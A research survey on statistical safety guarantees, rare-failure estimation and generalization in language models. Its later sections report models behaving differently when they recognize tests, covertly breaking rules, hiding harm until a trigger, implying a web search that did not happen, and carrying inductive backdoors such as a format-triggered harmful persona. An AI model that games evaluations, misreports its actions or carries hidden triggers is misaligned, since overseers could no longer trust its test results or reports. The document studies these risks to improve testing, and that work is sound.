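If no mentor is available, a system may still have a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain for a reward of zero or follow a policy learned in training. The policy's reward is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent knows how far each input is from the training data, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

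If losses grow with distance and the expected distance is infinite, an agent that tries the policy on its first input regardless of distance can have infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore explores only within a limited radius, which limits the loss from any single mistake, and stops using the policy in regions where it has proved harmful. The radius is larger when the agent has more steps ahead. Average regret goes to zero if inputs are i.i.d. draws from a fixed deployment distribution, which can differ from the training distribution.

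The number of regions to explore grows exponentially with dimension, so dividing each of ten dimensions into ten parts gives ten billion regions. If all inputs are very far from the training data, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because the agent can't find out whether the policy works there without risking a huge loss.

### Restricting a model to one subject

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound the probability of off-topic replies without assumptions about the prompts. Their method, VALID, pairs a capable language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide doesn't receive the prompt as input, so an attacker can't manipulate it.

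The large model proposes a reply $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. VALID releases the reply only if $L(y\mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, where the developer chooses $k$. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then the system declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability that the system gives the reply $y$ is at most

$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

The guarantee holds because the system never returns a reply that fails the check, and a reply $y$ that passes has probability at most $2^{kN}G(y)$ on each of the $T$ tries.

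Suppose $k = 8$, $T = 4$ and a reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives an off-topic reply an average probability of $2^{-12}$ per token, the bound is $2^{-78}$, or about $3\times10^{-24}$. If it gives a good medical answer an average of $2^{-4}$ per token, the bound is far above 1 and the answer always passes.

Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. But the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden reply separately, and there are astronomically many. The bounds for all forbidden 20-token replies add up to less than 1 only if the guide gives those replies a combined probability of less than about $10^{-49}$. Emde and colleagues compute the certificate for a finite sample of off-topic replies, so the total risk remains unknown.

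They report tight bounds and few unnecessary refusals in tests on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. These subjects suit the method because a small guide model can learn what ordinary text about them looks like. A general assistant has to discuss almost anything, so its guide would have to give substantial probability to text on nearly every subject, including harmful text. Even within a narrow subject, the guide may reject a good reply that repeats an unusual name from the prompt, because it scores the reply without the prompt. The certificate also doesn't cover accuracy, so a certified medical chatbot can still recommend the wrong dose.

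## What tests can establish about rare failures

A developer can also leave a model unrestricted and test it many times. Rare failures allow a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality gives.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

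$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 such trials the limit is 0.03%, about a fortieth of the limit from Hoeffding's inequality. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would still mean 3,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a billion takes three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years of testing at one trial per second.

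No formula can lower this limit using pass-or-fail results alone, because a model that fails 0.03% of the time passes all 10,000 trials in one test out of twenty. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$. A developer who then fixes the failure and repeats the same trials can't return to the $3/n$ limit, because the trials are no longer held out.

The trials also need a judge that recognizes failures. If the judge misses half the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Several methods can assess lower failure probabilities by using more information than whether each trial passed or failed, but each adds an assumption.

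### Rare answers to a single prompt

Most safety tests record one answer per prompt. But a chat model usually picks its tokens at random, so a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards. For each request, they compared the answer made by always picking the most probable token with 10,000 random answers.

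| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests by mistake. The actual judge flagged far fewer for Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate must have been lower than one in 10,000 for that model, but the rate may differ between models.

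Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, which applies importance weights to answers $y$ drawn from a deliberately unsafe model $q$. If $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the probability that the original model $\hat p$ gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\hat p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right].$$

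For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe model gives it half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe model, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000. The average over all 500 is then about 1/10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely produce no harmful ones.

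To make the unsafe model, the researchers compare the original model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to that activity as the model generates text. To keep the two models from differing too much, they also mix in the original model's token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

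The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. It therefore supports the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but not for the paper's much smaller estimates, some of which are below one in a billion. In theory, the average is correct for any unsafe model that can produce everything the original can. But a finite sample will probably miss a kind of harm that the unsafe model hardly ever produces, and the estimate will then be too low without any warning. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

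An estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about a slightly different one. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid sampling error. A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the model's token probabilities give the exact probability of each branch. Their algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. Even if the search misses many of them, the total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, so it is a proven lower bound.

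In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. A search of 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least $4\times10^{-7}$ at the ordinary sampling temperature. Sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful and gave an upper limit of 5%, so the true probability could lie anywhere between these figures. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Proving by search that the probability of harm is below one in a million would require covering harmless answers with a combined probability of more than 99.9999%.

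### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Risk in deployment also depends on which prompts people send, and a million users will probably send worse prompts than those in a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how much worse. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behavior, however small. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

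The line relates the logarithm of the number of prompts to the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$. On this scale, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts a straight line for a broad class of distributions. In a made-up example, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt might halve with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Probability of the behavior |
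|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who saw only the first two rows could forecast the others, although the model would probably have behaved well throughout the test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of 3,000 or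 more on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a more realistic measure, the share of sampled answers that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 17 percentage points on average, and in 75% of cases it was right about whether that prompt would succeed more than half the time.

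The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or similarly bad, and varied the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. They forecast how probable the bad answer would be under the worst of many system prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the bad answer more likely than not. On those questions, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

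These forecasts are useful, but they aren't guarantees. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assume that the line continues. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains an unusual phrase that always defeats the safeguards. The ten worst prompts out of 1,000 would almost certainly not include it, so the phrase wouldn't change the forecast. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it.

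Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their reworded requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the other 70%. The forecast worked well, but the split was random, so most of the original requests had rewordings in both groups. A test on entirely new requests would have been harder.

### Estimating the probability from the network itself

Importance sampling has to find examples of the failure. Sometimes a failure's probability is easy to estimate even though nobody can find an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, $2^{-256}$.

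Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of rare failures in AI systems without having to observe them. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active at once, and each was active on 1% of inputs, its estimated probability would be $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. This assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the true probability would be 1%.

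Wu and Hilton, who worked at the center, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew the tokens of each input independently from one of eight distributions, such as Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion trial runs, lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

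Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. A third used only the network's final internal state. It split each of the 65,536 observed states into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states. It then counted how many would produce the token. The search methods were more accurate, and all three beat ordinary sampling.

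This ranking depended on an adjustment Wu and Hilton made before scoring the methods. They corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. The search methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. Recombining states avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent.

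Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It multiplies the probability of reaching the first stage by the probability of reaching each later stage from the one before. Eight stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in 100 million. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It was the best method in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety audit, recombining states was better because it erred on the high side.

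These experiments are a long way from a guarantee for a chat assistant. The models were tiny, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. The center also describes a fundamental problem with modeling a network one layer at a time. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed would estimate the chance of agreement at 50%.

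### Certificates for safety judges

All of these tests need a judge, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* proves limits on how often a judge is wrong. The judges in the paper are models that label a prompt and its answer as safe or unsafe. Each limit applies to answers from a fixed generator to prompts from a fixed distribution, and it holds with 95% confidence.

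The certificates are compression bounds, but they are much tighter than those for pretrained models because only the judge's fine-tuning has to be described. The judge starts as an existing safety classifier, which the researchers choose before they see the data. In the most compact version, the change that fine-tuning makes to an 8-billion-parameter judge can be described in 80 bits, plus small overheads. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and all its certificates were vacuous.

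For the judge Qwen3Guard-8B with compact fine-tuning, the results were:

| Dataset | Examples | Error rate on test data | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The last limit is within a percentage point of the measured error. LoRA produced a more accurate judge on that dataset, with an error rate of 14.1%, but no useful certificate. Unlike ordinary testing, certification lets developers use all their labeled examples for training. But an ordinary test gives a tighter limit if they hold out enough examples. About 10% of the data was enough on the two smallest datasets, and about 1% was enough on Aegis.

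A certificate of 17% can't support a claim about rare failures. If 1% of a generator's answers are harmful, a judge could miss every one of them and still meet the limit. The certificate also no longer holds if the generator, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the distribution of prompts changes. The developer then has to collect labeled examples from the new distribution and compute a new certificate. Training the generator to score well with the judge also invalidates the certificate, because it changes the answers being judged.

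### Which inputs have to match

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed the requirements for statistical guarantees in a 2020 exchange on Hubinger's post *Learning the prior and generalization*. A safety claim based on tests needs the test inputs to match the deployment inputs. Whether the training inputs also match the test inputs matters for capability, since models usually do better on inputs like those they were trained on.

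The rule of three does not depend on the data used to train the model. Suppose a developer trains a model almost entirely on English and then tests it on 10,000 messages drawn at random from a bank's Swahili-speaking customers. If the model makes no serious mistakes, the limit of 0.03% holds for those customers, however much their messages differ from the training data. But 10,000 clean trials on English web text would not establish this limit for the bank's customers, even though that text matches the training data.

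A guarantee is therefore possible even when inputs differ from the training data. The difficulty is getting a random sample of deployment inputs before deployment. Under the bound based on the largest density ratio, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3% if some inputs are 100 times as likely in deployment as in the test. If some inputs can't occur in the test, it sets no limit on their failure rate. A developer can keep the test sample representative of deployment by checking a random sample of real outputs after release. This works for errors that are tolerable in small numbers, but it can't prevent a first catastrophe.

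### When a model can recognize a test

Test inputs can also differ from real ones in ways that people overlook but a model picks up, such as having an unusually neat scenario or a fictional company name. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results don't apply to real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but never on a task it recognizes as a test, and it fails to recognize one test in 1,000. Its failure rate under testing is then one in 100,000, so it has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 trials without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.03%, but the model's failure rate on real tasks is more than 30 times higher.

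Models can partly distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Both models and people recognized tests more easily when the model in the transcript was acting as an agent than in ordinary chat. The models studied are now old, so these figures don't show how well current ones do.

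Models can also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that training OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly reduced its rate of covert actions across 26 tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the paper found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

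The Alignment Research Center suggests that estimating very low probabilities could help detect models that hide harmful behavior during tests. Even a model that is very good at recognizing tests will sometimes mistake one for real use, so its probability of deliberate harm under testing should be higher than a harmless model's, though perhaps too low for sampling to detect. The center acknowledges that this fails if the model waits for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved.

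A more practical remedy is to build tests from real usage. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers described having a new model rewrite the final answer in anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Such tests are hard to distinguish from real use because nearly all of the text is real. They revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

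These tests still miss some changes that the new model would cause. The users in the recorded conversations were replying to an older model, and they might have asked a more capable one for different things. If the new model can use tools, the tester has to simulate the tools' responses, which may reveal that it is a test. Recorded conversations also can't include requests that only become possible after release, or attacks designed for the new model.

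## Training experiments in which the data are controlled

Tests of a finished model rarely show which inputs are new to it, because nobody can search all of its training data for similar ones. Researchers who build the training data know exactly what the model was trained on and can change one property at a time. Their experiments can't guarantee how another model will behave, but they show which behavior training produces when several would achieve the same loss, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

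### How wide the range of training tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to work out a linear function from examples in the prompt. Each task has its own ten weights, and the answer to an input is the weighted sum of its ten coordinates. The prompt contains up to 50 inputs with their answers, but not the weights. The weights form an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space. The researchers picked a central direction and trained each model only on arrows within a certain angle of it, from 15° up to 180°, which includes all directions. They then tested every model on arrows in all directions.

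Models trained on ranges below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the range and worse outside it. Models trained on ranges of about 120° or more did equally well everywhere, even on tasks 55° beyond the edge of the range. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the threshold rose to about 135°. The tasks beyond the edge lie outside the support of the training distribution, so the theorem by Ma and colleagues gives no guarantee for them.

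Goddard and colleagues found that transformers trained on task ranges of 45° or more did better on distant tasks than a perfect predictor for the training distribution would have. The perfect predictor would treat every task as lying inside the range, so for a task outside, it could at best choose the closest task inside. If the range is 60° and the new task points in exactly the opposite direction, that choice has an expected squared error of 3, while always answering zero has an error of 1. The transformers could beat the perfect predictor only because training had not reduced their loss to the lowest possible value.

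The number of different training tasks also mattered. The researchers trained a further 480 models, varying this number from 4 to 2,048 along with the angle. Models trained on few tasks from a wide range memorized them. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range could solve new tasks within that range, and only models trained on many tasks from a wide range could solve tasks everywhere. However, the models specialized to a narrow range needed fewer examples in the prompt, because their training had already limited the likely answers.

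In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the center, so the successful models had been trained on most of the range. But the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where only 75% of directions lie within that angle, and it was the same for models with two, three and ten layers. It was about 135° for a classification task and either 60° or 135° for a nonlinear one, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments on harder kinds of shift, in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution or when all the new tasks were at right angles to the training tasks.

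Ma and colleagues ran a simulation to accompany their theorem. They pretrained a transformer on functions of varying smoothness and tested it on 100,000 random functions, with and without a shift in the distribution of tasks. The errors with and without the shift were close at every level of smoothness, and both fell for smoother functions at about the predicted rate. In a more abstract experiment, *In-Context Algebra*, transformers learned to do arithmetic with symbols whose meaning changed from one sequence to the next, and could also handle algebraic structures absent from training.

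These results are encouraging for large language models, which are trained on a wide variety of tasks. But the threshold is an angle, and nobody knows how to measure the angle between summarizing a contract and debugging a program, so a developer can't check whether a training mix is past the threshold.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model might also have to use what it has learned for a different kind of task. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

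The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the others badly. In a larger test on simulated systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

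This test could have been unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and still didn't recover Newton's law.

They found a similar gap in Othello, a board game. Networks trained only to predict the next move in 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. The researchers then gave each board an arbitrary yes-or-no label, fine-tuned the networks on a few labeled games, and checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, pretrained transformers scored 0.70, and transformers without pretraining scored 0.71. Pretraining improved this score for the four other types of network,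 but it made all five types worse at telling different boards apart. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong one with exactly the same legal next moves as the real board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure with planets to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training the model represented neighboring positions as no more alike than distant ones. After training, it had learned the layout of space only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training, which taught the models to recover from small errors.

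They then varied how many past positions the model could use, and checked which physical quantities they could predict from its internal activity with a linear formula. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity the formula explained.

| Past positions available | Shape of the elliptical orbit | Gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

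Models with a long memory fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and models with a short memory computed forces, as Newton did. Both learned from the same kind of data. The long-memory models predicted future positions more accurately, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest prediction error would get Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues suspect that only Newton's would work in radically new situations, but they call this speculation. They also didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, which matters because a network might not use a force for a new task even if researchers can read that force from its activity.

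The orbit models were trained only on coordinates, whereas a large language model has been trained on physics textbooks, so we can infer little from their failure about how well a chat assistant does physics. But their failure shows that near-perfect prediction on new examples of the training task is weak evidence that a model will do well on a different task, even when the same simple law governs both.

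### Data that fit two rules

The orbit data followed one true law, but another experiment gave networks data that fit two rules equally well, to see which they would learn. The rules were mathematical groups, which are sets with an operation for combining any two elements. In a small example using the numbers 0 to 3, addition on a four-hour clock and binary addition without carrying give the same answer for 12 of the 16 pairs. They differ only when both numbers are odd, as with 1 + 1, which is 2 on the clock and 0 without carrying. The 12 shared answers don't determine which operation a network trained only on them should apply to the other four pairs.

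The researchers used larger groups whose tables agreed on more than half of the entries, and trained small networks on only those entries, varying nothing but the random starting weights. In the largest run, with 10,000 networks and two groups of 24 elements, 93% of the networks learned neither rule, 6.5% learned one and 0.5% learned the other. Networks that learned the more common rule tended to have smaller weights, a lower training loss and a lower local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory. This supports the idea that training favors simple solutions. But the three measures rose and fell together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters, and many networks with low complexity followed neither rule.

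Language-like data can be ambiguous in the same way. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used a classification task that a model could solve either by counting or by a hierarchical rule. LSTMs always learned the hierarchical rule, while the rule that transformers learned depended on the random seed and the training settings.

In a further test with groups, the researchers took networks that had already learned one complete table and continued training them on the shared entries alone. Although these entries were consistent with what the networks had already learned, 7% or 8% of the networks, depending on the group, partly lost the rule elsewhere while still getting every shared entry right. Developers of large models take a similar risk whenever they train a model further on prompts that don't exercise all of its existing behavior.

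### Further training on prompts where two behaviors agree

In 2026, researchers tested this risk on large language models, mostly a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They trained the models on prompts where two patterns of behavior give the same result, then tested them on prompts where the results differ. In one setting, each training prompt told the model to respond in the language named by a tag, and the tag was always English. Before training, the model followed this instruction at least 95% of the time. After training, it answered in English even when the tag was Spanish. When the researchers trained on Spanish tags instead, the model still obeyed a tag for English.

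Similar changes occurred in other settings. A model trained on mathematics problems with instructions to answer correctly still answered correctly when told to play a careless student. A model whose training prompts all said to mention plants still mentioned plants when told to mention animals. But a model trained to mention elephants mentioned cats instead when told to.

The team compared four training methods. Two used reinforcement learning with different reward functions, one had the model imitate its own earlier answers, and one had it imitate another model's answers. Imitating another model changed behavior most often, even though that other model would have answered in Spanish when asked. The new behavior therefore came from neither model. Imitating its own answers changed a model less often, but any change is surprising. A model that learns from its own samples starts at the lowest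 possible expected log loss, so reducing the loss can't explain the change.

One possible explanation is that training shrinks unused weights. Suppose a model's output is 5 times a switch that can be 0 or 1, and the switch is always 0 in training. The output is then always 0, whatever the multiplier. If training shrinks unused weights by 0.1% per step, the multiplier falls from 5 to about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, and the model nearly ignores the switch. This fits the finding that behavior changed most easily when the prompt contained a switch with only one setting in training. It doesn't explain why the model kept its many other unused abilities.

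The researchers counted a change as transfer only if the trained model kept more than 90% of the original model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A critic objected that this was too lenient, because imitation training often makes a model worse at following instructions in general, and ignoring a request for Spanish might be just one symptom. The researchers replied that they saw many cases of transfer at a low learning rate, where they wouldn't expect such damage. They also tightened the criterion to require more than 90% of the original performance on olympiad problems and on FollowBench, a test of instruction-following. The main conclusions held, and training a model to imitate its own answers now compared better with the other methods because it had done less damage.

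The revision answers most of the objection. A model that keeps nine tenths of its general ability to follow instructions but ignores one instruction has lost something specific. However, the researchers didn't choose their settings at random, so the share of settings with transfer isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training would have this effect.

Frontier post-training also uses far more varied prompts. In these experiments, only some kinds of variety helped. A model trained with tags for English, French and German also followed an unseen tag for Spanish, but one trained with tags for English, British English and Scottish English did not. Mixing in large amounts of unrelated instruction-following data made little difference.

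### Selecting among behaviors a model already has

Reinforcement learning may change behavior on unfamiliar prompts by making one existing pattern more common. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to show this. A policy is a rule for responding to prompts, and they treat a model as a mixture of several:

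$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If training changes only the weights, each policy gains or loses according to its average reward $r_i$ on the training prompts. With $w_i$ proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, gradient ascent changes $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$w_i(r_i - \bar r),$$

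where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight pulls further ahead, even if it behaves worse on prompts outside the training set.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts with two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise the same. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on questions marked B fell from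 40% to zero. Training on B instead made the model play mostly Bob and reduced accuracy on A to zero.

The model hadn't lost the ability to answer, since the questions were identical. Training on one set of prompts had changed its behavior on prompts not used in training, because the choice of character affected both. The result held for three other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two real sets of questions replaced the labels. In a larger version with 20 policies and six labels, training on three labels raised accuracy on them to about 60% and reduced accuracy on the other three to zero.

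Another version labeled the questions by year. Its three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 mostly selected the policy that stopped at 2025, and further training on questions from 2026 selected the one that stopped at 2026. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout. Regular retraining on recent data might therefore fix failures only after they appear. But none of the policies answered questions from 2027, so reinforcement learning could not select one that did.

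The team that trained on language tags got the opposite result with years. Its prompts told the model to write like a seven-year-old if the year was 2025 and formally otherwise, and in training the year was always 2025. When the year changed to 2026, the model still wrote like a child. A condition on the date survived training in the other experiment, where the model had learned it from fine-tuning, but not in this one, where it came from an instruction in the prompt. Nobody has tested whether that explains the different results.

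Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as proof that such failures are possible, but don't expect natural failures to look much like the ones in their models. Their post-training starts from a model with two named characters who refuse each other's questions, unlike real post-training. They removed simplifications such as the labels one at a time, but found it hard to remove them all at once.

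### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behavior far outside it. In earlier work on emergent misalignment, models fine-tuned to write insecure code became harmful in conversations unrelated to code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) show that harmless training data can also have broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant gives a 19th-century name for a bird species. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

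Other datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the old German names of cities that now belong to Poland or the Czech Republic acted as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes took Israel's side on political questions. In a more dangerous case, the researchers wrote 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, each harmless alone, such as a taste for Wagner's music. Training on all of them made the model adopt Hitler's persona and give broadly harmful answers. When the researchers put the facts in a distinctive format and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary examples, the persona appeared only in prompts with that format, so a buyer's tests could easily miss it.

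In another case, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior was in the fine-tuning data. The researchers trained a model to have the good aims of the robot in the later Terminator films. They then told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, and it adopted the murderous aims of that film's robot.

A model could learn the bird names without changing its behavior on anything else. Suppose $B$ is the hypothesis that the assistant belongs to the 19th century, and $N$ is the hypothesis that it does so only when naming birds. Both give the training data $D$ the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged:

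$$\frac{P(B\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(N)}.$$

If $B$ is 100 times as probable as $N$ before fine-tuning, it is still 100 times as probable after fine-tuning on any number of bird names. Betley and colleagues think pretraining favors $B$, because GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by people who are old-fashioned only about birds. This makes the broad change reasonable in a sense, although no developer would want it. The explanation also agrees with work on harmful medical advice, in which a narrow version of the behavior needed larger weights than a broad version that fit the data equally well. Betley and colleagues concede that they found this explanation after seeing the results.

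The effect also appeared in some experiments on open models, so it isn't peculiar to GPT-4.1. But developers don't normally finish training with a few hundred examples of one behavior. Other researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces in a model's internal activity, and that mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removes them. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be a poor guide to what broader training does, such as the kind that produces chat assistants.

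### How well anyone can predict the result

In all these experiments, models extended what they had learned beyond the training data, or lost behavior there. The results often made sense afterwards but were much harder to predict. The team that worked with language tags expected larger models to resist transfer more, but smaller models did so instead. It also expected instruction-following data to reduce transfer, but the data barely reduced it.

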